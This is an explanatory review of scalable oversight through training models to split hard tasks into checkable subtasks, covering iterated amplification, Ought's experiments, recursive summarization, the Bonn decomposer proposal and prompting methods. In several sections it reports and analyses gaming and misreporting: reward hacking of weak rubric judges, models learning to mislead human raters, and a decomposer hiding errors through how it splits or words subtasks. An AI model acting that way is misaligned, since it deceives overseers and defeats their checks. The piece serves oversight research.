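# Training Reasoning Models to Split Hard Tasks into Subtasks That a Human-Level Model Can Solve and Check

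## Why a model's work might be checked in small pieces

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising an AI model on tasks whose results the supervisor cannot judge directly. Anthropic's *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) defines it in terms of systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. An older definition, which *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) traces to 2016, concerns making good use of limited human oversight. A supervisor can therefore fall behind because the work is too difficult or because there is too much of it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI already writes 75% or more of their new code, and Bodkin and colleagues warn that the volume could overwhelm human reviewers long before the code becomes too hard for experts to understand.

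One proposed remedy is to have a model break a hard task into subtasks, each small enough for a person or a model of about human ability to solve and check. A last step combines the solved pieces. The idea comes from iterated amplification, a 2018 training scheme in which people did the splitting, but the newer proposal is to train a model to do it. Bodkin and colleagues know of no documented instance of a leading AI developer using a scalable oversight protocol in production, so for now the case for splitting rests on argument and experiments.

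### How a reward trains a model

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a grader gives the attempt a number called the reward, and training adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. A reasoning model is a language model trained, mostly through reinforcement learning, to write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. (Users could already get older models to write out intermediate steps by asking, a technique called chain-of-thought prompting.) Every major general-purpose model now goes through this training, according to Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*.

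The Chinese company DeepSeek published one version of the method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). For each question the model writes 16 answers. A program compares a mathematical answer with the known result, or runs a piece of code on test cases. In the simplest account, which Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* gives, a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. The training procedure then compares each reward $r_i$ with the rest of its group:

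$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}$$

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right answer gets a value of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes the right answers more probable and the wrong ones less probable, in proportion to these values. With this final-answer reward, nobody grades the reasoning that leads to the answer. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero from an existing language model using only this reward and an equally weighted one for correct formatting. The model's accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

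The formula uses only the rewards, so if the grader gives a 1 to a wrong but plausible answer, training reinforces that answer exactly as much as a correct one, and the model produces more like it. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model scores well by exploiting flaws in the scoring without doing the task better.

### Tasks with a checker and tasks that need judgement

For some tasks, the grader can be a program. A unit test runs code on a chosen input and compares the output with the expected one. A proof assistant, such as Lean, accepts a mathematical proof only if every step follows by the rules of logic, so the difficulty of the proof hardly matters to the supervisor. Anthropic reports that its model Claude, working largely on its own for 11 days, wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Someone who trusts Lean and has checked that the theorem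 is stated correctly can accept the result without following the argument. Unit tests give less assurance because they cover only the inputs someone thought to include.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, calls tasks with clear criteria for success "crisp" and tasks without them "fuzzy". Fuzzy tasks can still be used for training when people judge them well. For example, people can tell whether a picture contains a bus even if they would struggle to define one, so their judgements make a good reward. Problems arise with fuzzy tasks that people systematically misjudge. One example in the paper is deciding how much a set of laboratory results shows about whether a future model will be safe.

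DeepSeek ran into the same limit in practice. Its researchers had no dependable rule for scoring tasks such as writing, and they warn that rewards assigned by another model become easier to exploit as training goes on. They used such rewards for reinforcement learning only in the last 400 steps of a 1,700-step stage.

A partial solution is to split the judging into smaller pieces. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) give a judge model a list of criteria written for each question. On a set of medical questions, their best variant did up to 31% better, in relative terms, than training on a single overall rating. But this method still requires a competent judge. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on medical and science questions with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and had a panel of three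 much stronger models grade the same answers. The weak judge's scores kept climbing while the panel's levelled off. At intervals during training, the researchers measured what share of the criteria the weak judge had newly begun to credit were ones that all three panel models rejected. That share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With a stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend.

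In about a third of the cases where the judge wrongly gave credit, the criterion required two things and the answer supplied only one. Each criterion was already a small question, so splitting an evaluation into small questions does not by itself make the verdicts sound.

The evidence on human judges is shakier. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, studied reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which the reward imitates human ratings. They reported that training raised people's approval of a model's answers by 6 to 14 percentage points while correctness barely changed, and that people with limited time accepted wrong answers more often after training. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found serious faults in the study's code, which they describe in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts).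 In the reading-comprehension task, the software had cut the stories so short that about 86–88% of the questions were unanswerable, and the reward model was not given the story. They reran one of the experiments with a newer model and gave both the model and its grader the full text. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% and the reward hacking disappeared.

They did not repeat the part with human evaluators, and they accept that training on approval creates an incentive to mislead, so it is still unclear how strongly ordinary training leads models to mislead human judges. Their rerun is still relevant to splitting tasks, because when they kept the newer model but took away the full text again, it learned little beyond guessing. A grader needs to see the relevant material, and splitting a task into subtasks is one way to make that material fit in view.

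### Two hundred contracts

A company has 200 supplier contracts. A new rule forbids it from paying any one supplier more than $1 million a year without a public tender, so it asks a model to find the contracts that break the rule. The model's supervisor is a lawyer who can read and understand one contract at a time.

The model returns a list of seven contracts, which the lawyer can check by reading them. But the lawyer can't check the unstated claim that the other 193 are in order without redoing the whole job. If the reward depends on the lawyer's approval, a list that omits a well-hidden breach gets the same reward as a complete one.

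The *decomposer*, the model or person that splits the task, writes 200 subtasks, one for each contract. Each subtask is to determine whether the contract commits the company to paying more than $1 million a year and, if so, whether there was a tender. The *solver*, which may be the same model as the decomposer, answers each subtask and cites the clause it relied on. The *trusted judge*, a person, or a model of about human ability whose values people accept, decides whether each subtask was done well. Here the judge is the lawyer, who reads one contract and one answer at a time. *Recomposition*, the step that combines the subtask solutions, puts every contract with a confirmed breach on the final list.

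Each of the 193 contracts that the list left out now has an explicit answer that the lawyer can check. If the answer for contract 57 is wrong, the lawyer can find the mistake there, and training can penalize that answer (through a subtask reward) instead of the list as a whole. Several lawyers can work in parallel. If one contract runs to 900 pages, the decomposer can split it too, and keep splitting the pieces. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) describes the same repeated division for overseeing a model that condenses the opinions of thousands of citizens, with the work split until a person can reliably oversee each piece.

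Two of the contracts, however, are with the same supplier. Each is worth $600,000 a year, and they break the rule only when counted together. The final list is wrong even though the solver answered both subtasks correctly and the lawyer was right to accept both answers.

A better split would catch this by having each subtask also record the supplier's name and the yearly sum, so that recomposition could add up the sums by supplier. But if two suppliers with different names belonged to one parent company, the subtasks would need to record ownership as well. The lawyer cannot instead compare all the contracts with one another, because 200 contracts form 19,900 pairs and more than 1.3 million triples, and this lawyer cannot take in even two contracts at once. A good split therefore depends on the decomposer seeing in advance which facts in different pieces bear on one another.

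### The argument as five premises

*Superalignment with Dynamic Human Values* (Mai, Kaczér and colleagues, 2025) sets out the proposal for reasoning models. It uses the term *part-to-complete generalization* for the hypothesis that a model rewarded for acceptable parts will also combine them into an acceptable whole. The two $600,000 contracts failed at this step. The hypothesis is one of five premises that must hold before approval of the parts can justify trust in the whole.

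1. Many hard tasks can be split into pieces within the judge's reach. Important tasks for which every split leaves some piece as hard to judge as the original would refute this.
2. A model can learn to find such splits. Decomposers that, even after training, keep losing part of the original question or keep producing pieces too hard for the judge would refute this.
3. The judge's verdicts on the pieces are reliable. Judges who accept wrong answers to subtasks about as often as they accept wrong answers to whole tasks would refute this.
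4. Acceptable pieces make an acceptable whole. Realistic tasks on which the judge rightly accepts every piece, and the combined result is still often wrong, would refute this.
5. The check still works when the decomposer has reason to mislead. A decomposer that can regularly get a bad result approved by choosing how to cut the task would refute this.

Researchers do not assume that the first premise holds for every task. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) presents a method for tasks that do not decompose easily, in which the task stays whole and each specialist supervises from within their own field. Bowkis and colleagues expect that experts will still disagree about some pieces of a safety assessment. They think splitting still helps as long as each piece is easier to judge than the original, but how far that is true remains an open question for them.

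Evidence for the second premise is easy to misread, because a model can learn to split tasks either to get more answers right or to make its work easier to check. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) distinguishes between using decomposition to improve performance and using it to direct supervision where it is needed. Most published work trains models to give better answers. A model trained this way may split a task into pieces that suit a strong solver but that the lawyer can't read.

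A judge who checks work in small pieces must be very reliable on each piece. A lawyer who is right about each contract 99% of the time, with independent errors, has only about a 13% chance ($0.99^{200}$) of getting all 200 right. At 99.9%, the chance is 82%. Splitting a task can also make the judge less accurate. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected judgements from 416 people on 3,957 safety-related questions. In one condition, a model divided the question into subtasks and filled in the answers it was confident of, which the person could then edit. Overall accuracy rose slightly, from 62.5% to 64.5%. But on questions that the model got wrong when working alone, where a human check is most needed, people were right only 21.8% of the time, against 36.2% for people working unaided. The comparison is observational, and the filled-in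 answers may have lowered accuracy on these questions more than the splitting did. On the largest of the eight datasets, the model had answered 96% of the subtasks, so people mostly reviewed its work.

The fourth premise is harder to satisfy for research evidence than for sums of money. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten research papers, each giving some evidence that a new model is not scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden objective). A reader who treats the papers as independent will conclude that the risk is low. If all ten rest on the same unproven assumption about how models work, the risk is much higher than it looks, even though no single paper contains a mistake. Nobody has a list of the shared assumptions, so the evidence can't be grouped by assumption the way sums of money can be totalled by supplier.

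A decomposer could hide the pair of $600,000 contracts without making a false statement, by giving the lawyer the original 200 questions and leaving out the supplier's name. Training can also make problems harder to find, even if the model has no aim of hiding them. Bowkis and colleagues point out that optimising for approval leaves behind the errors that reviewers are least likely to catch. A judge's accuracy on a model's work before training may therefore overestimate the judge's accuracy on the same model's work afterwards.

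## Iterated amplification and the proposal to train the decomposer

Some tasks have no usable training signal. Nobody can write down the best design for a city's transit system for a model to copy, people's ratings of a proposed design may be far off, and finding out how well it works takes about ten years. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) proposed iterated amplification, a method that builds the missing signal out of smaller questions that a person can answer.

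The method, as OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) describes it, assumes that a person who cannot do a whole task can still name its parts and do very small pieces of it unaided. Someone defending a computer network might split the job into considering attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and how the two might interact. One of the smallest pieces might be deciding whether a single line in a log file looks suspicious. Leaving out the interactions would create the same kind of gap that hid the two $600,000 contracts.

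### How the model learns from the person

A person, H, works with several copies of X, the model in training. Given a question Q, H asks a copy of X a useful subquestion, reads the answer and then asks another. After a fixed number of subquestions, H answers Q. Christiano and colleagues call this combined system $\text{Amplify}^H(X)$. X is then trained to give the same answer to Q directly, without H or the other copies. As X improves, H gets better answers to the subquestions, so the combined system also improves and gives X better answers to imitate.

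Answering every training question this way would take too much of H's time, so a second model, H′, learns to imitate H's moves. Four processes run in parallel:

1. H answers a sample of questions with X's help, and the software stores each exchange as a transcript $(Q, Q_1, A_1, \dots, Q_k, A_k, A)$.
2. H′ learns from the transcripts to predict H's subquestions and final answers.
3. H′ takes H's place and answers many more questions with X's help.
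4. X learns to predict these answers from the questions alone.

In all four processes, what counts as a good answer depends entirely on how H chooses subquestions and combines the results, with no comparison to a known correct answer. Expert iteration, the similar method behind the chess and Go program AlphaZero, differs mainly in that the rules of the game determine who has won.

### Two rounds on a small question

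A small version of one of the paper's tasks uses eight lockers. Each locker contains a slip with a locker number on it, and no number appears twice.

| Locker | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slip | 4 | 6 | 8 | 7 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 5 |

The question is which locker you reach if you start at locker 1 and follow the slips four times. X sees the whole table but at first answers at random. H can only open one locker at a time.

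In round one, H gets two-step questions. For two steps from locker 1, H opens locker 1 and finds a 4, opens locker 4 and finds a 7, and answers 7. For two steps from locker 7, H finds a 2 and then a 6, and answers 6. H doesn't need X for this. X trains on many such answers, for many different arrangements of slips, until it can answer two-step questions directly.

In round two, H gets the four-step question. H asks X which locker is two steps from locker 1, and X answers 7. H then asks which locker is two steps from locker 7, and X answers 6. H gives 6 as the final answer, and X trains to produce it directly. H does not follow four slips in a row, and nobody supplies the correct answer from outside.

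Three-step questions also belong to round one, since H can answer them with three lookups. Round two then covers everything from four to seven steps, with one extra lookup for the odd numbers. Each further round doubles the range, so five rounds are enough for 63 steps. (The real training has no separate rounds, and X works on all these levels at once.)

Mistakes pass from lower levels to higher ones in the same way. If X gets 98% of two-step questions right and its errors are independent, the combined system will get only about 96% of four-step questions right, and X will learn from the wrong answers too. Christiano and colleagues found that, in their version of the task, the combined system was slightly less accurate at each level than X was one level below.

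### The five toy tasks

Christiano and colleagues tested the method on the locker task, with 64 items, and on four other puzzles.

| Task | How H splits a question | Queries to H during training |
|---|---|---|
| Follow a permutation for up to 63 steps | Ask for half the steps, then half again from there | 7,000 |
| Find a variable's value in a list of 64 assignments | Look up its definition, then ask for the two variables it depends on | 6,000 |
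| Find the label shared by a group of connected points | Ask for a point nearer the labelled one, then ask for that point's label | 20,000 |
| Find the distance between two points in a network | Ask for the first point on the way, then for the distance from there | 24,000 |
| Add up a function over all inputs that match a pattern | Fill the first blank with 0, then with 1, and add the two sums | 10,000 |

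X learned all five tasks almost as fast as a model trained on the correct answers. That model used tens of millions of correct answers, whereas H supplied only thousands of splits. The method reduced the expert's work, but not the computation. X still trained on a very large number of answers, which H′ and X had to generate. Producing one answer took between 3 and 10 calls to each model, and X trained on it about ten times, so generating the data took about as much computation as learning from it, roughly doubling the total per question.

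In every task, H was a short hand-written program rather than a person. OpenAI put off using people because they would have complicated the experiment. The simplest questions, such as what is written on one slip, always got a correct answer, and the rules for combining subanswers were exact. The researchers had therefore designed the puzzles so that a good split existed, the smallest subquestions were answered reliably, and correct subanswers produced a correct final answer, all of which can be uncertain in real tasks. The experiments showed that a model can learn steadily from targets that change during training, even with no correct answers to keep them fixed. Christiano and colleagues say explicitly that they learned nothing about whether people can split interesting real-world tasks.

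The method also discards the decomposition after training, so the finished X answers directly and may have learned shortcuts that treat the problem as a whole. Christiano and colleagues count this as an advantage, because solving a problem piece by piece can be much less efficient. But a supervisor then has no subtasks to inspect. If a company trained a model this way to review its 200 contracts, the lawyer would again receive a bare list of seven, and could base any trust in it only on how the model was trained.

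Christiano and colleagues expect the method to carry over to real tasks because collaboration only has to help a little. If ten copies of X working together do only 10% better than one copy alone, X can still learn from their combined work. The copies can work one after another, and they have no rival interests or office politics. Human organisations lack these advantages and still often outperform individuals.

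### When people did the splitting

The research organisation Ought tested whether people can work by *factored cognition*, which means breaking up thinking into many small, mostly independent tasks done by people who do not know the larger purpose. Ought's *Factored Cognition* explains the idea with a thought experiment. Someone has 15 minutes to answer a question but can delegate up to 100 pieces of it to equally capable assistants, who also have 15 minutes each. If every assistant has another 100 assistants, the second layer has 10,000.

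*Solving Math Problems by Relay*, by Goldhaber and Evans, reports an early test with 103 volunteer programmers in late 2018. Each player spent ten minutes on a mathematical programming problem, then handed over notes and code to someone new. The players started 40 problems and solved four. They worked for 48 hours in total, an average of 72 minutes per problem. One player working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per problem.

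The comparison is loose. There was no control group, 15 of the 40 problems had five players or fewer, and Goldhaber and Evans think that practised players might do better. The failures are more informative than the success rate. One participant recalled opening ten pages of notes and, in a few cases, spending the full ten minutes reading what others had tried. Progress came when an earlier player had left a self-contained job, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. On the problem with the longest chain, a single faulty line of code was still there when the last of 41 players took over, because finding it required understanding both the problem and the program in ten minutes. These players had no rival interests either, so passing on information can use up the available time even when everybody wants the same result.

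Solving a task in pieces is also harder than judging a solution, so the relay may be too severe a test for oversight. Ought (2020) tested judging on its own. An expert read a film review and made a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert supported the claim with subclaims and each subclaim with quotations, while another expert picked quotations against each step. Judges who had not read the review each saw only one step and estimated how likely it was to hold. The claim counted as false if the judges found any step unlikely.

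This procedure was right 69% of the time on 49 claims, about half of them true. Judges who saw the claim with quotations but no subclaims reached 65%, and judges who saw only the claim reached 55%. Ought collected 2,722 judgements and chose the rules for combining them afterwards. It chose them separately for each condition, to get the best result while keeping false acceptances low. Under other rules, accuracy with subclaims fell as low as 55%. The results also do not establish that adding subclaims was better than using quotations alone.

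The judges often disagreed about the same step, and under one of the rules they accepted nine false claims. In eight of those cases, they overlooked that crucial evidence was missing. One claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had reached the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims established that the film made political statements and that the reviewer was excited to see it spread. But the reviewer was excited about the film's artistic treatment of history, and no subclaim linked the excitement to the film's politics. A judge can easily miss a gap like this because each statement looks reasonable and nothing indicates that evidence is missing.

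### Books in small passages

Wu, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI applied the idea to a much larger task, summarizing whole novels, in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021). They wanted people to be able to train a model to do this without reading the books themselves. The model, a version of GPT-3, could take in only about 1,500 words at a time, and the books averaged more than 100,000.

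A fixed program cut each book into passages. The model summarized the passages, then summarized groups of those summaries, and continued until one summary covered the whole book. At every level, people wrote example summaries or chose the better of two, and the model trained on these choices with reinforcement learning. To judge an upper-level summary, a person compared it with the lower-level summaries it was made from, not with the book. Collecting the same data from people who had read the whole book would have cost over 50 times as much per example.

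The researchers tested the model on 40 popular books from 2020, which it had not seen in training. Two people read each book, wrote their own summaries and rated the model's. More than 5% of the best model's summaries received 6 out of 7, as some human summaries did, but on average the model did much worse than people. Its summaries of whole books also scored much lower than its work on any of the individual pieces.

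Errors at each level had accumulated. The method allows this because a person who sees only the lower-level summaries will approve a summary that accurately repeats a mistake in them. EleutherAI also saw errors increase with depth when GPT-3 solved arithmetic problems using a hand-built decomposition, where one wrong step makes the final answer wrong. In the book experiment, feedback on the higher levels did not help much. A model trained only on the opening passages of books and a single summary of those passages did about as well as one trained on every level.

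The fixed cuts caused other mistakes. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the main character's hand. The rest of the chapter shows that this is an invitation to dance, but the model had only the passage and reported a proposal of marriage. A mystery novel may also mention a detail that becomes important only 200 pages later. Wu and colleagues suggest that a model which learned where and how to split might avoid some of these errors. They doubt it would avoid all of them, because a growing resentment can be a major theme of a book even when every sign of it is too slight to appear in any chapter summary.

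### Splits that a developer improves by hand

Two years later, Ought had a human developer design and repeatedly revise the split. In *Iterated Decomposition* (Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues, 2023), the developer starts with a simple sequence of subtasks for a language model and runs it on examples with known answers. The developer then looks through the intermediate results to find the step that failed, improves that step or splits it further, and runs the sequence again.

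One task was to say whether a medical trial used a placebo and, if so, to describe it. The original program answered from the paragraph of the paper it rated most relevant. Most of its errors came from picking the wrong paragraph. A revised program applied the question to each paragraph and pooled the answers, which raised accuracy on whether there was a placebo from 71% to 98% in 48 trials. For describing the placebo, a better choice of paragraphs raised accuracy from 25% to 65%, though on only 20 trials.

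Part of the revised program copied how the developers read a trial. It listed the groups of participants, described what each received, and checked whether one of them received a placebo. This part contributed almost nothing, so a split that makes sense to a person may be of little use to the model. A simple search for words such as "placebo" and "open-label" answered 94% of the yes-or-no questions correctly but got only 10% of the descriptions right, so the yes-or-no questions are a weak test of skill at splitting tasks.

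The researchers then took a method they had developed for other questions about medical trials and applied it to 100 questions about language-technology papers from the QASPER collection. Accuracy rose from 38% to 55% with a better way of selecting text, and then to 69% with worked examples in the instructions for the answering step. The final version had the same two steps as the original, selecting text and then answering, so most of the gain came from doing those steps better rather than from splitting the task more finely.

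Reppert and colleagues split tasks both to get better answers and to make the reasoning easier to supervise. Where accuracy improved, it was mostly because the splits helped the model make better use of long papers. The developers could tell which step to repair because they always had the correct answers. A developer couldn't identify the faulty step this way on a task whose answer nobody knows.

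### Why people became the bottleneck

In iterated amplification, people split only some of the questions. H′ learns to do most of the splitting by imitating them, so it needs enough good examples. The toy tasks needed up to 24,000 queries even though each had a simple rule, and Christiano and colleagues expect realistic tasks to need many more. Mai's undated slides, *Towards Scalable Alignment of Reasoning Models*, call the assumption that people can split difficult tasks strong and very expensive.

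The experiments support both complaints. Ought's procedure wrongly rejected 12 true claims about films, and in eight of those cases, mistakes by the experts who built the argument contributed to the result. Each claim they were splitting up was about a text of about 5,000 characters. Wu and colleagues avoided having people split the tasks by using a fixed program, but it works only for summaries and cannot adapt to the book. Reppert and colleagues got better splits by having skilled developers study each failure, which takes time for every new kind of task.

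H may also be unable to split a task well when the task is beyond human ability, because H has to know which parts of the problem affect one another, and people may not understand that. Christiano and colleagues foresaw that a very capable X might eventually take over finding useful subquestions. Reppert and colleagues likewise expected language models to create and correct the splits once developers had tools that a model could use to trace its errors. Neither group trained a model to do this.

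### The 2025 proposal

Mai and colleagues at the University of Bonn propose a two-loop algorithm that trains the decomposer with reinforcement learning. The decomposer would learn from how well its splits work instead of imitating human ones, so it could in principle find splits that no person would think of.

The outer loop keeps a human-level model in line with what people want. People give this model feedback on tasks they can judge themselves, for instance through the human ratings used to train chatbots. The decomposer then trains on hard tasks, with the updated model as its solver and judge. The loop repeats for as long as the system is in use.

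The inner loop runs once for each hard task:

1. The decomposer splits the task into subtasks.
2. The human-level model solves each subtask.
3. The same human-level model judges each solution and gives it a reward $r_i$.
4. The decomposer combines the solutions into an answer to the original task.
5. A verifier, a program that works by fixed rules, checks this answer and gives it a reward $R$.
6. Reinforcement learning adjusts the decomposer to make splits with a high total reward more likely.

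For a task with $n$ subtasks, the total is

$$R + \sum_{i=1}^{n} r_i$$

In the contract example, the human-level model would take over the lawyer's job as well as the solver's and rate its own answer on each contract. The decomposer would put together the list of breaches, and the verifier would compare it with a correct list. A split that left out suppliers' names would lose the final reward whenever it missed a pair of $600,000 contracts, so over many such tasks the decomposer could learn to ask for names. (Because the subtask rewards are simply added up, it could also gain by writing more subtasks than it needs.)

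The human-level model does not learn from any of these rewards. In iterated amplification, X grows stronger with every round, but here the solver stays at a human level, so any superhuman ability has to come from how the decomposer splits the task and combines the results. No person or human-level judge checks that combination, which is why the proposal depends on part-to-complete generalization. After training, however, the system still solves tasks through pieces that a person can read, so the lawyer would receive 200 answers and not just a list.

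Mai and colleagues designed the outer loop to accommodate changes in human values. In some earlier schemes, people train the first model and models then supervise each other, which leaves no way to incorporate later changes in what people want. In this proposal, people keep correcting the human-level model, which also solves the subtasks, so a correction affects new solutions immediately. The decomposer changes more slowly. If people began objecting to a certain way of combining personal data, the updated model could refuse a subtask that openly asked for it, but a decomposer that had learned to combine harmless-looking pieces would keep doing so until further training discouraged it.

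### Who verifies a superhuman answer

The algorithm needs a verifier that can recognise a correct answer to a task beyond human ability, and Mai and colleagues assume that one exists. This is reasonable for mathematical proofs, which a proof assistant such as Lean can check. But where such a checker exists, a developer can train a model on final answers alone, as DeepSeek did, and does not need the subtasks to check the answer.

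The subtasks could still help with other things people care about. Suppose a company asks a model to make its website faster, and the verifier is an automatic speed test. The model could get full marks by removing the security checks, but a judge that saw the removal as a separate subtask could object. Mai and colleagues describe their rewards in roughly this way, with the verifier checking correctness and the human-level model checking whether each piece agrees with human values. The proposal is strongest for tasks like this, where a program can measure the result but not whether the model reached it acceptably.

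It is much weaker for the tasks that motivated iterated amplification. No set of rules can determine whether a transit plan is the right one or how much a set of experiments shows about a model's safety. Christiano and colleagues designed their method to work without any outside measure of success, and the Bonn proposal brings one back. Leaving out the verifier would not help, because the remaining rewards depend only on the subtasks, and a decomposer could collect them by setting easy subtasks that ignored half of the original question.

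Developers could instead train the decomposer on tasks with known answers and then use it on others. For the contract review, they could hide breaches in sample contracts, so they would know the correct list in advance. The decomposer would then have to generalize from samples that people could construct to cases with difficulties they had not foreseen, and developers could not use the verifier to check whether it had succeeded on those cases.

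### One model as solver and judge

Having the same model solve and judge the subtasks weakens the check. A model that misreads a clause when it answers a question about a contract may misread it again when it rates the answer. Suppose the model gets 20 of the 200 contracts wrong. A judge that catches 80% of the errors, whatever their cause, misses 4 of them, while one that shares most of the solver's misunderstandings and catches only 20% misses 16. The human-level model may rate solutions more accurately than it produces them, but experiments are needed to find out how much more accurately.

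This arrangement has one advantage over ordinary training with a model as judge. The solver does not learn from the ratings, so it has no incentive to write answers that merely please the judge. But the decomposer does learn from them, and it writes the subtasks. It may learn to write "confirm that this contract complies" instead of "find out whether this contract complies" if the human-level model gives the first wording higher ratings. In the experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues, a model found many such weaknesses in a weak judge through training alone. The final reward would discourage the leading wording only when it resulted in a wrong answer that the verifier could detect.

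Mai and colleagues argue that many separate checks make the system harder to exploit, because a bad solution would have to satisfy several independent constraints at once. But the checks in their algorithm are far from independent, because one model does all the judging, and a wording that misleads it about one contract will probably mislead it about the other 199. A developer could use a different model as the judge, or have people judge a random sample, without changing the rest of the algorithm.

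The judge also faces subtasks unlike those it trained on. People correct the human-level model on tasks they select, while the decomposer writes new ones and changes its style as it learns. Wu and colleagues met a similar difficulty in the book experiment, where each round of training changed the lower-level summaries, leaving the upper levels with unfamiliar material. Regular updates would help only if people included some of the decomposer's own subtasks in the feedback. Mai and colleagues assume that the model's judgements stay consistent from one piece to the next, and they acknowledge that their method does not address what objectives the decomposer may acquire in training.

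### No experiments so far

The 2025 paper contains no experiments. Mai and colleagues cite DeepSeek-R1, which learned to plan and correct itself through reinforcement learning, as part of their evidence that a model can learn to split tasks for a human-level solver. But R1 was trained to give correct answers, and its reward did not favour steps that a weaker model could carry out or judge.

The mAI alignment lab's project page, *Scalable Oversight by Learning to Decompose Tasks*, gives a slightly more concrete plan. The decomposer is to write subtasks in a restricted format, keep each one within a weaker model's abilities, and get as many final answers right as possible. The page lists only two outputs from the project, the 2025 paper and a conference talk. In his slides, Mai lists designing a benchmark for part-to-complete generalization as the first of the next steps and implementing the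 method as the second. The lab still listed the project as current in January 2026, but its news up to then included no test of the algorithm.

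## Decomposition by prompting: chain of thought, least-to-most and isolated subquestions

A developer can get a model to split a task without training it by putting a few worked examples in the prompt. "Decomposition" can refer to any of three ways of doing this. The model can write its steps in one continuous text, answer a list of subquestions in order while seeing its earlier answers, or answer each subquestion in a separate call that contains only that subquestion. The method determines what the model sees while it works on each part, and therefore what a judge has to read to check that part.

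### One word problem in three formats

A supplier delivers 12 boxes of 40 bolts to a factory each week. The factory uses 60 bolts a day, 5 days a week. How many spare bolts does it have after 4 weeks?

A *chain of thought* is the running text a model writes as it works through a problem. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) introduced the prompting method. For example, the model might write that 12 boxes of 40 make 480 bolts a week, that five days at 60 use up 300, and that this leaves 180 a week, or 720 after four weeks. A judge who sees only "this leaves 180 a week" can't tell whether it is right. The judge needs the problem and the earlier sentences, and has to work out what question each sentence is supposed to answer.

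*Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Zhou, Schärli and colleagues, 2022) introduces *least-to-most prompting*, which makes the questions explicit. One call asks the model for a list of subquestions, such as how many bolts arrive each week and how many the factory uses. Further calls answer them in order, and each call includes the questions and answers so far. The original problem always comes last, so a judge of the last step has to consider the whole problem again, although with 480 and 300 already worked out.

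With *isolated subquestions*, the model answers each question in a separate call that contains only that question. One call contains "A supplier delivers 12 boxes a week with 40 bolts in each. How many bolts is that?" Another is for the factory's weekly use, given its daily use and five-day week. A third contains "480 bolts arrive and 300 go out each week. How many are spare after 4 weeks?" A judge can check any of these without reading the others.

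But suppose the decomposer leaves out the five-day week and writes, "A factory uses 60 bolts a day. How many does it use in a week?" The solver reasonably answers 420, and the judge approves it. The final result is 240 spare bolts instead of 720. A judge that saw the whole problem could have caught the mistake. Isolating a step makes it easier to check but hides whether it was the right step, which was the problem with the two $600,000 contracts.

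### What the prompts did for accuracy

Researchers first developed these formats to get better answers. Wei and colleagues put eight worked examples in the prompt, and the largest models more than doubled their scores on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. Models with far fewer than 100 billion parameters wrote fluent but illogical steps and did worse than when they answered directly. Two controls suggest that the content of the steps mattered. Scores barely improved when models wrote a row of dots instead of steps, or when they wrote the steps after the answer.

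Zhou and colleagues wanted models to solve problems harder than the examples in the prompt. Their best-known result is on SCAN, a set of more than 20,000 short commands that a model must translate into actions. "Look thrice after jump" becomes one jump followed by three looks. In the hardest version, the test commands need longer action sequences than the training commands. An OpenAI model of the time, code-davinci-002, got 99.7% of the test commands right with least-to-most prompting and 16.2% with chain of thought.

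Both prompts contained the same 14 examples of translating a command. The least-to-most prompt added 8 examples of breaking a long command into short ones, which the often-quoted figure of 14 leaves out. The researchers chose the 14 to cover the full meaning of the command language. A script expanded the model's shorthand into the final sequence. Two other models reached only 76% and 61% with the same method.

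The remaining errors are relevant to checking individual pieces. Of the 13 failures, 7 came from treating "after" as "and". In one of them, the model translated both halves of a command correctly but put them in the wrong order. The model made similar errors when joining the last letters of a list of words. Least-to-most prompting solved 74% of 12-word lists, against 32% for chain of thought. Most of its errors came from dropping or repeating a letter while joining, and very few came from misidentifying a word's last letter.

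On ordinary word problems, where the split is less obvious, the gain was small, with accuracy on GSM8K rising from 60.9% to 62.4%. Accuracy rose more on problems with at least five steps, from 39.1% to 45.2%, and fell slightly on those with two. The model could solve almost every problem it had failed once a person wrote the decomposition, so the difficulty lay mainly in finding the split. Examples of splitting word problems did not teach the model to split a common-sense question such as whether Aristotle used a laptop. Models not trained to split problems can do worse when told to divide and conquer, which is one reason to train the skill.

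*Decomposed Prompting* (Khot, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) uses a separate call for each subquestion. A decomposer writes one subquestion at a time and names a handler for it. The handler may be a model prompted with its own examples, a search engine or another decomposer. A small control program returns the answers to the decomposer, which uses them to write the next subquestion.

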